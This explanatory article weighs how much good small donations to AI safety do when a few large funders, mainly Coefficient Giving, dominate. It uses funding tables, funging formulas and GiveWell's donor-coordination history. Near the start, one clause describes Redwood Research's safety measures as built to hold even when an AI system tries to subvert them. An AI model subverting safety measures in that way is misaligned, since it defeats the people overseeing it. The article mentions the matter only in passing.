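# Counterfactual value of donations to AI safety when a few large funders dominate

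## Who funds AI safety work, and what does a donation's counterfactual value mean?

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. AI companies and governments do part of this work. Nonprofits do much of the rest, and they depend on donations, most of which come from a few very large funders. The counterfactual value of a donation is how much more good happens with it than would have happened without it. This comparison is hard to make for an individual who gives to AI safety, because what would have happened without the gift often depends on what one very large funder would have done.

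Donations pay for salaries and, in technical research, for computing power. The examples in Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) include Redwood Research, which develops safety measures meant to work even when an AI system tries to subvert them; Epoch AI, which publishes data on how fast AI is advancing; and MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers.

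### The funders

The largest source of money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The couple work through Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded and which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient's staff find, investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures funds most of them. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient covers.

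Coefficient also takes on donors other than Good Ventures. They provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed across all its causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It offers advice on AI safety to people who give at least $250,000 a year. Here, a small donor is an individual who gives less than that, and a large funder is a foundation, fund or adviser that moves tens of millions of dollars a year or more.

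Longview Philanthropy does similar work for other wealthy people. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who gives what in the field, describes Longview as mainly a donor adviser, with private funds for people who give over $100,000. Longview makes its recommendations independently of Coefficient, though Coefficient refers donors to it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has organized the giving of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn since 2019. Part-time recommenders, twelve of them in 2026, decide how to allocate the money. SFF was for years the obvious alternative to Coefficient, but in 2026 Moskovitz, one of the two people behind Good Ventures, joined Tallinn as a second funder. Manifund reports that he is paying $29.03 million of the $63.13 million recommended in the main round, or nearly half.

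Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, funds work on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between AI systems, and animal welfare. It does not seek donations. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, has an "AI resilience" program that covers AI model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview that the two organizations overlap a good deal in the areas they choose (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

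The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a much smaller funder, which took donations of any size and made small grants to individuals and new projects. EA Funds, the program that housed it, counted more than 820 grants from 2017 on, worth just under $35 million in total. That is about a tenth of what Coefficient committed to AI safety in August 2026 alone. The LTFF closed that month. Its managers had other work they thought was more valuable, and they wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that some of their favorite grants had been legally complex for the charity behind the fund.

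EA Funds has started a successor to the LTFF, the Transformative AI Fund, with about $1 million. Most of the LTFF's remaining money is going through Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding round whose other backers include Tallinn and Moskovitz. Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* treats the Transformative AI Fund as a new fund, so the old evaluation of the LTFF does not carry over to it. Small donors who relied on the LTFF or the Emerging Challenges Fund to choose grants for them now have to decide again where to give.

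Manifund, which publishes the funder bulletin, is a website where people post proposals publicly and anyone can fund them. It also gives budgets to "regrantors", people who know the field and use their own judgment to decide which projects to fund. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 of their grants, totaling $5.1 million.

These funders often support the same organizations. For example, the research nonprofit FAR.AI said its 2025 backers included Coefficient, SFF and Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

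### How much each funder gives

The amounts below come from the November 1, 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin. A dash means that the bulletin has no figure.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser to Good Ventures and others | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Owner of a stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60M | $200M |
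| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled money from over a dozen donors | – | $100M |
| SFF | Tallinn's money, with Moskovitz's from 2026 | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Joint round for several funders | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation | $10M | $20M |
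| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that also makes grants | $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | – | about $10M |
| Manifund | Open funding platform | $6M | $8M |
| LTFF, then Transformative AI Fund | Public fund for early-stage work | $1.2M | $4M |
| **Total** | | **about $566M** | **about $1,852M** |
| **Coefficient's share** | | **72%** | **54%** |

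Manifund calls many of these numbers best guesses, so they need checking against the funders' own figures. Its $409 million for Coefficient in 2025 is the sum of two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a narrower figure of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024. Using that figure in the table lowers Coefficient's 2025 share only from 72% to 69%.

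The billion for 2026 is softer. Coefficient said in September that it was on track to commit more than that to AI safety, with biosecurity counted separately. A commitment can cover several years, though. Redwood Research's grant of more than $70 million runs over two years, and Epoch AI's $68 million over three. The forecast has also moved quickly: as late as March, Berger warned in Coefficient Giving's annual letter that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. (Coefficient has promised another $1 billion this year to the global health programs that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends. The two billions are easy to confuse.)

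The other large entries for 2026 rest on even weaker evidence. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but it had not published a list of them by November 1, and its $250 million entry is an estimate. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share for 2026 rises back to 62%. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring material that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its causes, including animals. Astralis has no entry for 2025, although it had deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, so the total for that year is probably a little low.

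Some money is also counted twice. Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, which also makes grants. The LTFF is paying into Lightcone Commons, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund's site. Manifund does not think this changes the overall picture, and the sums are small compared with Coefficient's. Most of the double counting inflates the other rows, so if anything it makes Coefficient's share look smaller than it is.

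The 72% is the share of funding that Coefficient's staff directed in 2025, and some of that money came from other donors. If outside donors supplied a fifth of its AI giving, as they did of its giving overall, Good Ventures paid for about 58% of the field's total that year. Moskovitz's 2026 contributions to SFF and Lightcone Commons raise the share that he and his wife fund. By any of these measures, their fortune pays for more of this work than anyone else's, and probably for more than half of it.

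### Counterfactual value, the marginal dollar and the funding bar

Suppose a three-person research group will close at the end of the month unless it raises $1,000, and only one donor is willing to give it. If that donor gives the money and the group stays open, the counterfactual value of the gift is everything the group goes on to achieve, minus what its three members would have achieved in other jobs.

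Now suppose the same person gives the $1,000 to an institute that needs $2 million for the year, where a large funder has promised to cover any shortfall. The institute gets $2 million whether or not the person gives, but the gift leaves the large funder with $1,000 more than it would otherwise have had. The counterfactual value of the gift is whatever good that $1,000 goes on to do. The institute may well be the better organization of the two, but its quality does not determine what the gift changed.

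Donors rarely know which of these situations they are in, so they have to weigh the possibilities. If there is a one in ten chance that the research group would close without the gift, the expected value of saving it is a tenth of what it would be if closure were certain. The counterfactual values of several gifts can also add up to more than the gifts achieved together. If the group had needed $10,000 and ten people had each given $1,000, with nobody else ready to give, each of the ten could truthfully say that the group would have closed without them. Counterfactual value is therefore much more useful for deciding what to do with the next gift than for dividing up credit afterwards.

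The marginal dollar is the next dollar that a donor or an organization would spend, as opposed to the average one. The funding bar is the lowest value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. A made-up funder with $10 million and four proposals shows how they are related:

| Proposal | Could use | Good done per dollar | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4M | 12 | $4M |
| B | $4M | 8 | $4M |
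| C | $5M | 5 | $2M |
| D | $5M | 3 | nothing |

The funder starts with the best proposal and works down until the money runs out, which happens partway through C. Its average dollar does 9 units of good. One more dollar would go to C, so its marginal dollar does only 5 units, which is also its funding bar. If the funder received another $3 million, it could finish paying for C, and the bar would drop to 3. Anyone who judged an extra gift by the average would overrate it by 80%.

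Coefficient Giving has historically worked in roughly this way. Berger writes in its letter that it has tried to equalize marginal returns, shifting money between causes until another dollar would do about as much good in any of them. The real process is much messier than the table, since every score is somebody's guess. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving named staff time as the main thing that keeps it from doing more. A proposal can be well above the bar and still get nothing because nobody had time to investigate it.

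In October 2025, Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, wrote that it could typically point outside donors to opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. In the table's units, those grants would be worth 10 to 25 per dollar, compared with 5 at Good Ventures' margin. Coefficient was recruiting donors when it made this estimate, and it was addressing people with at least $250,000 a year to give. Still, it knows its marginal grants better than outsiders do, and a large funder has no obvious reason to understate their value.

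### The small donor's puzzle

A small donor considering almost any AI safety organization has to ask why they should add money if a large funder already supports it, and why they should trust it if no large funder does.

The first question arises because Coefficient has the money to fill most gaps in the budgets of organizations it likes, so a gift of $1,000 may only save Coefficient $1,000, as in the case of the institute. The second arises because Coefficient can learn more about an organization than a small donor can. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grantmaking teams, and they can interview staff, ask for budgets and compare one group with dozens of others. A small donor usually has only the organization's website and a few evenings to research it. When the professionals have passed on an organization, they may have had a good reason that outsiders cannot see. Neither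 question would matter much in a field with a hundred funders of equal size, because no single funder could fill every gap and one funder's refusal would be weak evidence against an organization.

The first question assumes that the large funder would have filled the gap completely, and that it gives less when others give more. The second assumes that the funder looked at the organization and turned it down on the merits. Any of these assumptions can be false, depending on how the particular funder behaves.

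The second assumption would have been a poor guide in the case of Timaeus, a research group. Four of Manifund's regrantors gave Timaeus its initial funding, $143,000, in August 2023. It later merged with Resolution, a new alignment research organization to which Coefficient has given $160 million, its largest AI safety grant. A donor in 2023 who waited for Coefficient's approval would have missed the chance to help pay for Timaeus's start. However, Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), which gives this account, is a fundraising appeal that selected Timaeus as a success. It is also hard to know whether Timaeus would have found its first $143,000 elsewhere.

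## If a small donor gives, does the large funder give less?

Suppose someone gives $1,000 to an organization that Coefficient Giving also supports. Coefficient may then give it $1,000 less than it otherwise would have, $300 less, or the same amount. Grantmakers call this kind of cut "funging", from "fungibility". GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) used the word for spending that crowds out money other sources would have provided. Here it means a large funder cutting its grant because someone else gave, which frees the money for another use.

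How much a large funder cuts its grant in response to a small donor's gift depends on what it would have given without the gift, which nobody can observe. Last year's grant is a poor estimate of that amount. A funder that doubles its grant from $1 million to $2 million has still given $100,000 less because of the gift if it would otherwise have given $2.1 million. If a funder halves its grant only because it disliked the organization's recent work, the gift caused none of the reduction.

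### What a gift is worth when the funder responds

Let f be the fraction of each donated dollar that the large funder withdraws from its own grant. For every dollar given, the organization ends up with 1 − f dollars more than it would have had, and the funder ends up with f dollars more. Write v(organization) for the good the organization does with one more dollar, and v(freed dollar) for the good the funder does with a dollar it has saved. Then:

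value per dollar given = (1 − f) × v(organization) + f × v(freed dollar)

Take an organization that does 10 units of good with its next dollar and a funder that does 6 with a dollar it has saved. If the funder withdraws 70 cents for every dollar given, the gift is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 units per dollar. Other values of f give other results:

| f | What the funder does for each dollar given | Value per dollar |
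|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cuts its grant by $1 | 6 |
| 0.7 | Cuts its grant by 70 cents | 7.2 |
| 0 | Changes nothing | 10 |
| −1 | Adds $1 to its grant | 14 |

f can be negative because some funders give more when others do. Under the rules in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, an applicant can take part of its funding as a matching pledge, which at the standard rate pays $1 for each outside dollar up to a cap. That makes f equal to −1, provided the funders would really have kept the money otherwise. The gift is then worth 14 units and not 20, because the funder's extra dollar has to come out of something else that would have done 6.

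The formula can also be written as v(organization) − f × (v(organization) − v(freed dollar)), so funging reduces the gift's value by f times the difference in value between the two uses of the money. If that difference is small, f hardly matters. If the donor picks an organization worse than the funder's next grant, funging increases the gift's value. For example, with an organization worth 4 and a freed dollar worth 6, an f of 0.7 raises the value of the gift from 4 to 5.4.

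Usually f is an average over several possible outcomes. GiveWell estimates it this way for its own global health grants, including those to a program that gives children medicine to prevent malaria. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) puts the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would fund the program if GiveWell didn't at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. GiveWell also thinks that money freed at the Global Fund, one of those two funders, does about 14% as much good as the program. If we ignore any chance that the government would pay, a dollar in Sokoto keeps 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.14, or about 83%, of the value it would have without funging, and a dollar in Togo keeps about 44%.

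A reader asked GiveWell where those probabilities came from. A staff member answered that they were necessarily subjective guesses, though GiveWell had occasionally checked later how often programs it turned down found money elsewhere.

### Where the freed dollar goes

When a small donation frees a dollar of a large funder's money, the value of that dollar depends on what was stopping the funder from spending more. A 2021 critique of small donations, aimed at people who give alongside Open Philanthropy, covers three possible limits: a fixed yearly budget, a fixed funding bar, and a shortage of time to evaluate proposals.

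With a fixed yearly budget, the funder spends the same total whatever anyone else gives. Suppose the made-up funder with $10 million and four proposals has such a budget. If an outside donor gives $1 million to proposal A, which does 12 units of good per dollar, the funder needs to give A only $3 million and can put the other $1 million into C, which does 5 units per dollar. The gift therefore did 5 units of good per dollar, though the donor may believe it did 12. A gift to B has the same result. So does a gift to C, although the funder then changes nothing, because C still has room for more money. Every gift to an organization on the funder's list is worth the funding bar.

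With a fixed bar, the funder has more money than proposals it considers worth funding. It pays for everything that does at least, for example, 5 units of good per dollar, and keeps the rest invested. When an outsider covers $1 million of A's budget, the funder saves $1 million but has nothing new to spend it on. If it never spends that money, the savings do no good, and the gift in the first example is worth 3 units per dollar instead of 7.2. At the extreme, the critic wrote, the gift is really a donation to Dustin Moskovitz.

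The critic thought the shortage of time was the most plausible of the three. Such a funder would like to give more but cannot investigate proposals fast enough. A gift to an organization it already supports saves it money but probably no staff time, because somebody still has to look into the next renewal. The freed money then goes unspent until staff have time to investigate another grant. If nobody at the funder has looked at the organization yet, there is no grant to cut, and f starts at zero. But if the funder would have found and supported that organization a year later, the gift only gets it funding a year sooner. The critic concluded that small donors should look for things Open Philanthropy had missed and avoid topping up what it already funded.

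Coefficient Giving's own descriptions of its AI safety work in 2026 fit a shortage of grantmakers' time fairly well. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from May 2026, estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. With one fewer hire, that money would usually "just sit in an account for another year". A recruiter has reason to stress the shortage, but Coefficient gave the same account in September when reporting on its grants. Coefficient also limits its funding by expected return. In the discussion under the recruiting post, one of its grantmakers wrote that some grantees could put more money to good use, but not at the return Coefficient currently requires.

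Spending a freed dollar a year later is much better than never spending it. Coefficient does think money is worth more now than in two years, because organizations need time to hire and plan. If a year's delay reduced the value of a freed dollar by 20%, the 7.2 in the first example would fall to about 6.4.

### The moving bar

The critic was attacking a defense of small donations by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Todd replied that the bar can change. Funders who intend to give away most of their money set it by the value they expect from the last dollar they will ever give. When more money arrives from any source, they lower the bar a little, fund slightly weaker proposals, and give more in total. A dollar that a small donor frees is eventually spent, though this may take years.

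Todd illustrated this with a toy model in which donors have $10 billion for reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The returns fall in steps:

| Tranche of spending | Units of good per dollar |
|---|---|
| First $1 billion | 1,000 |
| Next $10 billion | 100 |
| Next $100 billion | 10 |
| Next $1,000 billion | 2 |

The large donors can pay for the whole first tranche and $9 billion of the second. Their dollars do 190 units of good each on average, but the last one does only 100, so 100 is their bar. If small donors then give $1 million in total, each of those dollars also does 100 units of good, because the second tranche still has room for $1 billion. That is about half the large donors' average and the same as their last dollar. This is true whether the small donors add to what the large donors fund or free money for them to use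 elsewhere, because either way another $1 million goes into the second tranche.

A second donor with $10 billion would lower the bar to 10. The first billion would finish the second tranche at 100:1, and the other $9 billion would go into the third at 10:1, for an average of 19:1. The next small donor's million would then earn a tenth of what it earned before. In this model, the value of a small gift depends almost entirely on how much money the largest donors have, because small donors give far too little to move the bar.

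Todd also applied the model over time. Suppose the large donors plan to give $1 billion a year for ten years, and small donors arrive with another $1 billion. The ideal total is now $1.1 billion a year. The small donors could give $100 million each year while the large donors keep to their plan. If the small donors instead give it all in the first year, the large donors should give $100 million that year and $1.1 billion in each of the other nine. Either way, the total over the decade is $11 billion. But someone who looked only at the first year of the second case would see the large donors give 90 cents less for every dollar from small donors, and would wrongly conclude that the gifts had achieved very little.

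One objection is that money in AI safety mostly pays for people, so once an organization has hired everyone it thinks worth hiring, its next dollar may do far less than its last. Todd answered that returns can drop sharply like this at a single organization but decline smoothly across a whole field, so there is nearly always something close to the bar to fund.

A more serious difficulty is that the freed money helps only if the large donors spend it in time. In 2021 there was reason to doubt that they would. Todd estimated that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with money and careers, were giving away about 1% of their capital a year. He thought about 5% would be better and expected large increases as funders hired staff and found more to fund. A commenter in the same discussion objected that waiting might suit global poverty but made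 little sense for AI, because the time to influence how the technology turns out is limited.

Coefficient's AI safety giving has since sped up, with commitments on course to be about six times as large in 2026 as in 2024. The bar has moved too, though the clearest record of this comes from global health. Coefficient states that bar as a multiple, where 1,000x means that each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It raised the bar to about 2,100x in 2023, partly because assets had fallen. By December 2025 Good Ventures' available assets were up roughly 50%, and Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) announced a small reduction to about 2,000x. Seven months later, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a cut to about 1,000x, mainly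 because Coefficient expected much more future money from Good Ventures and others.

These changes support Todd's view that the bar moves with the money available, and they count against the idea that Good Ventures will leave its fortune unspent. Coefficient also wrote that Good Ventures has long wanted to spend faster. But a freed dollar is worth only what the bar is when someone spends it. If a gift in December 2025 saved Coefficient money for global health, and Coefficient spent that money after July, the gift did roughly half as much good at the margin as the donor had reason to expect. There seems to be no published bar for AI safety, so donors there cannot track how it changes. Coefficient warned that its forecast depends on very volatile assets and that the future money may never appear.

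The formula can include the risk that the large funder spends too late. Let p be the chance that the funder spends a freed dollar in time to do 6 units of good, and assume that otherwise the dollar does nothing. The gift in the first example is then worth 3 + 4.2p units per dollar. If the donor could instead get 6 units per dollar from an organization that no large funder supports, the donor should prefer that organization unless p is above about 71%. People who expect AI to transform the world within three or four years will put p lower than people who expect it to take twenty.

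### Asking to be funged

A donor who trusts the large funder can use funging on purpose. Carl Shulman, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a consultant to Open Philanthropy, described how in *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin* (2016). The donor finds a grant that the funder is going to make anyway, gives to that organization, and emails the funder asking it to reduce its own grant by the same amount. This sets f to 1. The organization receives the same total, the funder has more left to spend, and the gift is worth as much as the funder's marginal dollar. Shulman suggested this indirect method because Open Philanthropy did not seem to have a way to take small gifts directly at the time.

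Shulman called this a lower bound. It means that a donor with no time for research can still do as much good per dollar as a foundation with a full-time staff does with its last dollar. Anyone who gives to another organization is implicitly betting that the organization will use the money better than the foundation would. Shulman considered that a strong claim but had made it repeatedly when advising donors, mostly about AI risk and effective altruism groups that Open Philanthropy had not yet started to fund.

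The bound may be lower than it sounds, because the funder might spend its last dollar many years from now, after the best opportunities have gone. Shulman illustrated this with logarithmic returns, where doubling a field's funding does the same amount of good whatever the field's starting size. On that assumption, the marginal dollar loses 90% of its value if the field's funding grows tenfold, and 99% if it grows a hundredfold. If this year's estimates hold, AI safety funding will more than triple between 2025 and 2026, which would cut the value of the marginal dollar by more than two-thirds on the same assumption. The real fall is probably smaller, because there are more people and projects to fund than a year ago and the work has become more urgent.

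The argument fails if the donor and the funder want different things. Shulman's example was the weight a person gives to animals or to future generations, which can change the value of a grant by orders of magnitude. For AI safety, the practical question is which other grants a freed dollar would go to. Funders rarely answer this directly, but Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy did in a section of calebp's *EA Funds organisational update* (2023), which announced that Open Philanthropy would match gifts to the LTFF. Zabel wrote that without the match, the money would probably go to other grants in the "longtermism" portfolio, which included AI safety, pandemic prevention and building up the effective altruism community. A donor who cared only about AI would therefore have valued the freed dollar somewhat less than Open Philanthropy did, and one who thought the community-building grants were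 harmful might not have wanted to free it.

It also fails if the freed money is spent too late, as in the calculation with p. An organization that produces 10 units of value per dollar may need the money this month, while the large funder's freed dollar goes unspent until it hires another grantmaker. Under those conditions, a donor who asks the funder to reduce its grant by the amount of the donation is in effect giving to the funder, which already has more money than it can grant.

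Finally, the funder has to cooperate. A grantmaker who moves $30 million a year moves about $15,000 per working hour, so in the five minutes spent on an email about a $1,000 gift, that person could have moved $1,250. A request involving a $100,000 gift may be worth a grantmaker's time. For most small donors, deliberate funging is useful mainly for thinking about what they need to beat.

### How often funging happens in AI safety

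The evidence on how large f is in AI safety is very thin. There seems to be no published estimate for any of the field's funders, and nothing like GiveWell's checks on programs it had turned down. The evidence is mostly remarks by grantmakers, some of them made while recruiting or raising money.

The most useful of these is in the discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A commenter who has sometimes served as an SFF recommender named five organizations that could each use another $10 million, including the AI testing group METR and the training program MATS. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of them, most within the past year. The Coefficient grantmaker declined to discuss particular groups but gave four general reasons why groups Coefficient had funded could still have funding gaps. Each reason has a different consequence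 for a small donor.

Some grantees are trying to get more of their money from other sources. A gift to one of these is unlikely to lead to a cut, since the grantee wants the outside money in addition to Coefficient's. Others could do some good with more money but fall below Coefficient's bar. A gift to one of these also leads to almost no cut (f is about zero), but by Coefficient's estimate it does less good than Coefficient's own marginal dollar. A third group has found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient cannot recheck every grantee every few months. A fourth is waiting for a renewal or an expansion. In these last two cases the organization keeps the whole gift for now, but Coefficient may take it into account when it sets the next grant, so part of the gift's effect is that the organization gets money sooner. The grantmaker added that sometimes there is no funding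 gap, because Coefficient has just approved a large grant that donors have not yet heard about.

In all four cases, the large funder does not immediately cut its grant in response to the gift. This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the worry, in which Coefficient tops up every good organization to a fixed total, so each outside dollar saves it a dollar. But the evidence is one person's comment, written in reply to criticism, and it doesn't show how much Coefficient withdraws later.

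How funders size their grants offers some further evidence. Coefficient's recent large grants run for two or three years, and a gift made partway through cannot change the amount already committed. Coefficient also says it encourages its strongest grantees to come back with bigger plans, so it probably doesn't subtract every $5,000 gift from what it gives them, though no public document seems to describe how it treats a grantee's other income at renewal. At SFF, recommenders estimate how much good each further dollar would do at each organization, and an algorithm turns the estimates into grants. A recommender who knows that an organization has just raised a lot of money should rate its next dollar lower, which would make f positive. But one stated aim of SFF's matching pledges is to defer to other donors on how much a grantee should receive, which would tend to lower f.

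The case of the LTFF, the public fund that closed in August, also suggests that large funders don't automatically fill gaps. In 2023 Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed support with an offer of $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. calebp, who ran EA Funds, expected that even with this money the LTFF would be about $640,000 a month short of funding the projects it thought deserved support. Open Philanthropy could have covered that shortfall but chose to keep the money for grants it preferred. Until the match ran out that December, each extra dollar from a small donor led Open Philanthropy to give $2 more.

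The best-documented case of Coefficient responding to other donors is again in global health. In April 2023 GiveWell's median forecast was that it would raise $421 million in 2024 from donors other than Coefficient, but it raised $307 million. Coefficient later listed that shortfall among its reasons for giving GiveWell more. If the other donors had given the full $421 million, Coefficient would have had less reason to increase its grant, which is funging. But Coefficient said the shortfall mattered less than a 44% upward revision in how it scored GiveWell's work, so nobody can calculate f from this case.

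In December 2024, Todd expected small AI safety donors to do best where Good Ventures does not fund, since it has no grant to cut there. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, Todd estimated that the bar in a recent SFF round was 1.5 to 3 times as high as elsewhere, so SFF was turning down proposals that would have been good enough for other funders. Todd also thought that donors could do somewhat better than Good Ventures by giving to organizations that got about 80% of their money from it, because relying so heavily on one funder is itself a problem.

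Even a gift of $1,000 can lead Coefficient to give less. Suppose a grantmaker subtracts an organization's other income from its budget and rounds the grant to the nearest $100,000. Most gifts of $1,000 will change nothing, but about one in a hundred will change the rounding and reduce the grant by $100,000. The average loss is still $1,000 per gift. A small gift avoids this effect only if the grantmaker ignores that kind of income altogether. That may well happen, but it depends on the grantmaker's habits and has little to do with the size of the gift.

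With so little evidence, a donor might reasonably guess that f is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7 for an organization that Coefficient already supports. If a dollar is worth 10 units at the organization and a freed dollar is worth 6, the value of each dollar given only falls from 9.2 to 7.2 across this range. Whether the funder spends the freed dollar in time matters more. At an f of 0.7, each dollar given is worth 7.2 if the funder does and 3 if it never does. The organization may be able to help the donor estimate f by saying when its next renewal is due and whether its main funder has ever reduced a grant because other money came in.

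## How can large and small donors share the same funding gaps?

A large funder can decide in advance how it will respond to small donors and tell them what it has decided. GiveWell and Good Ventures tried several approaches to this for global health charities between 2014 and 2016, and explained their reasoning in detail. No AI safety funder seems to have published anything similar, so the global health record is the best evidence of what each approach does.

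### Alice and Bob

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who both want to close the same charity's funding gap and could each do so alone. If Alice learns that Bob will pay, she does best to keep her money for something else, and the same is true of Bob. Each therefore has a reason to hide their plans and wait for the other to give first.

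Some made-up numbers show how the incentives work. The charity needs $1 million, and Alice and Bob have $1 million each. Both think the charity does 10 units of good per dollar until it has its million, and none after that. Each thinks their own second choice does 6 units per dollar and the other's second choice only 2. The table gives the good done, in millions of units, as each of them sees it:

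| | Bob gives $1M | Bob gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice gives $1M** | Alice 10, Bob 10 | Alice 12, Bob 16 |
| **Alice gives nothing** | Alice 16, Bob 12 | Alice 8, Bob 8 |

If Bob is going to give, Alice would rather not (16 is better than 10). If Bob isn't, she would rather pay for everything herself than leave the charity with nothing (12 is better than 8). The donor who convinces the other that they won't pay does better. If neither can find out what the other will do, in equilibrium each gives with a probability of 40%. The charity then gets nothing 36% of the time, even though both donors think it is the best use of their money.

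GiveWell's ideal was for Alice and Bob to be honest and pay half each. Both then score 14, because each has half a million left for a second choice. The scores add up to 28, the same as when one donor pays for everything. Splitting the cost therefore does no extra good, but it removes the reward for hiding.

The dilemma exists only because Alice and Bob disagree about what to fund next. Michelle Hutchinson pointed out in a comment under GiveWell's post that donors with similar values who trusted each other's judgment wouldn't mind who paid. They could fill the gap and give the remaining money to the best second choice they could find together.

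### The SCI compromise

GiveWell faced the same problem in 2014, when it expected Good Ventures to give a bit more than all individual donors combined. Good Ventures could have waited until the end of the giving season and then topped up every recommended charity to GiveWell's exact target. But then anyone who gave to one charity would in effect have been supporting GiveWell's whole list, and individuals would have had a reason to wait for Good Ventures. So Good Ventures decided on its grants and announced them before the season began. GiveWell also decided against frequent updates on how much each charity had raised, since donors might use them to offset each other's gifts.

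One donor had told GiveWell about a plan to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which supports treatment for parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor, who was keener on SCI, put the maximum at $8.3 million. If GiveWell acted on this, it would steer $1 million less to SCI from everyone else. SCI would then end up with about $6.3 million, the same as without the donor's gift. If the donor had kept quiet and given at the end of the giving season, SCI would have ended up with about $7.3 million.

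GiveWell set the target halfway between those two results, at $6.8 million, and the donor agreed. The gift raised SCI's total by $500,000, so f was 0.5 in the funging formula. A reader, David Barry, suggested giving more weight to whoever was moving more money. One version of this would have put the target at about $6.53 million, and the gift would have added about $230,000.

GiveWell said it was largely improvising, but its method was hard to game because it took the midpoint between two outcomes that the donor could not change by exaggerating. If GiveWell had instead taken the midpoint between the two opinions about SCI's maximum, a donor who claimed that SCI could use $25 million would have pushed the target above $15 million.

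### Fill, match or split

GiveWell could negotiate with someone who was giving $1 million, but not with thousands of people giving much less. For them it needed a general rule. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, compared three in GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015). Good Ventures could fill whatever gap individuals left, match their gifts, or commit to a fixed share of the gap. If a charity needs $10 million and individuals give it $3 million, the rules work out like this:

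| Rule | Good Ventures gives | Gap left open | What one more dollar from an individual adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill what is left | $7M | none | $0 |
| Match each dollar | $3M | $4M | $2 |
| Commit to half | $5M | $2M | $1 |

Filling closes the gap, but individuals' gifts then only save Good Ventures money. Karnofsky thought most donors would not notice this on their own, and he did not want GiveWell's recommendations to appeal only to people who misunderstood them. Matching gives individuals a stronger reason to give, but it also lets them decide how much Good Ventures spends. If they gave $6 million toward a $10 million gap, Good Ventures would have to add another $6 million, and the charity would have $2 million more than it needed. Splitting does not change individuals' incentives, because Good Ventures pays half of the gap whatever they do. However, part of the gap stays open if they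 give less than the other half.

Karnofsky chose splitting, except that Good Ventures would fully cover the most valuable gaps, which totaled $24.9 million, because getting them funded mattered more than incentives. Karnofsky also added up all the gaps that suited individual donors and looked clearly better than giving cash directly to very poor people. Good Ventures would give half of that total or $24.9 million, whichever was greater. Half was about $44.4 million, so Karnofsky recommended that amount. Good Ventures then filled the gaps in order of priority until the money ran out, which left the less urgent ones to individuals.

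This rule set the size of the top-charity grants for only one year. In 2016 Good Ventures began giving to GiveWell's top charities from an overall budget that did not depend on the size of their funding gaps. *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* (Karnofsky 2016) attributes the change mainly to a new view of the last dollar Good Ventures would ever give. Karnofsky imagined four ways that dollar might do five times as much good as a dollar given to the top charities. One was that reducing the risks from AI or pandemics might need billions of dollars. If each had an independent 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A 34% chance of doing five times as much good is worth about 1.7 times as much as a dollar given to the top charities.

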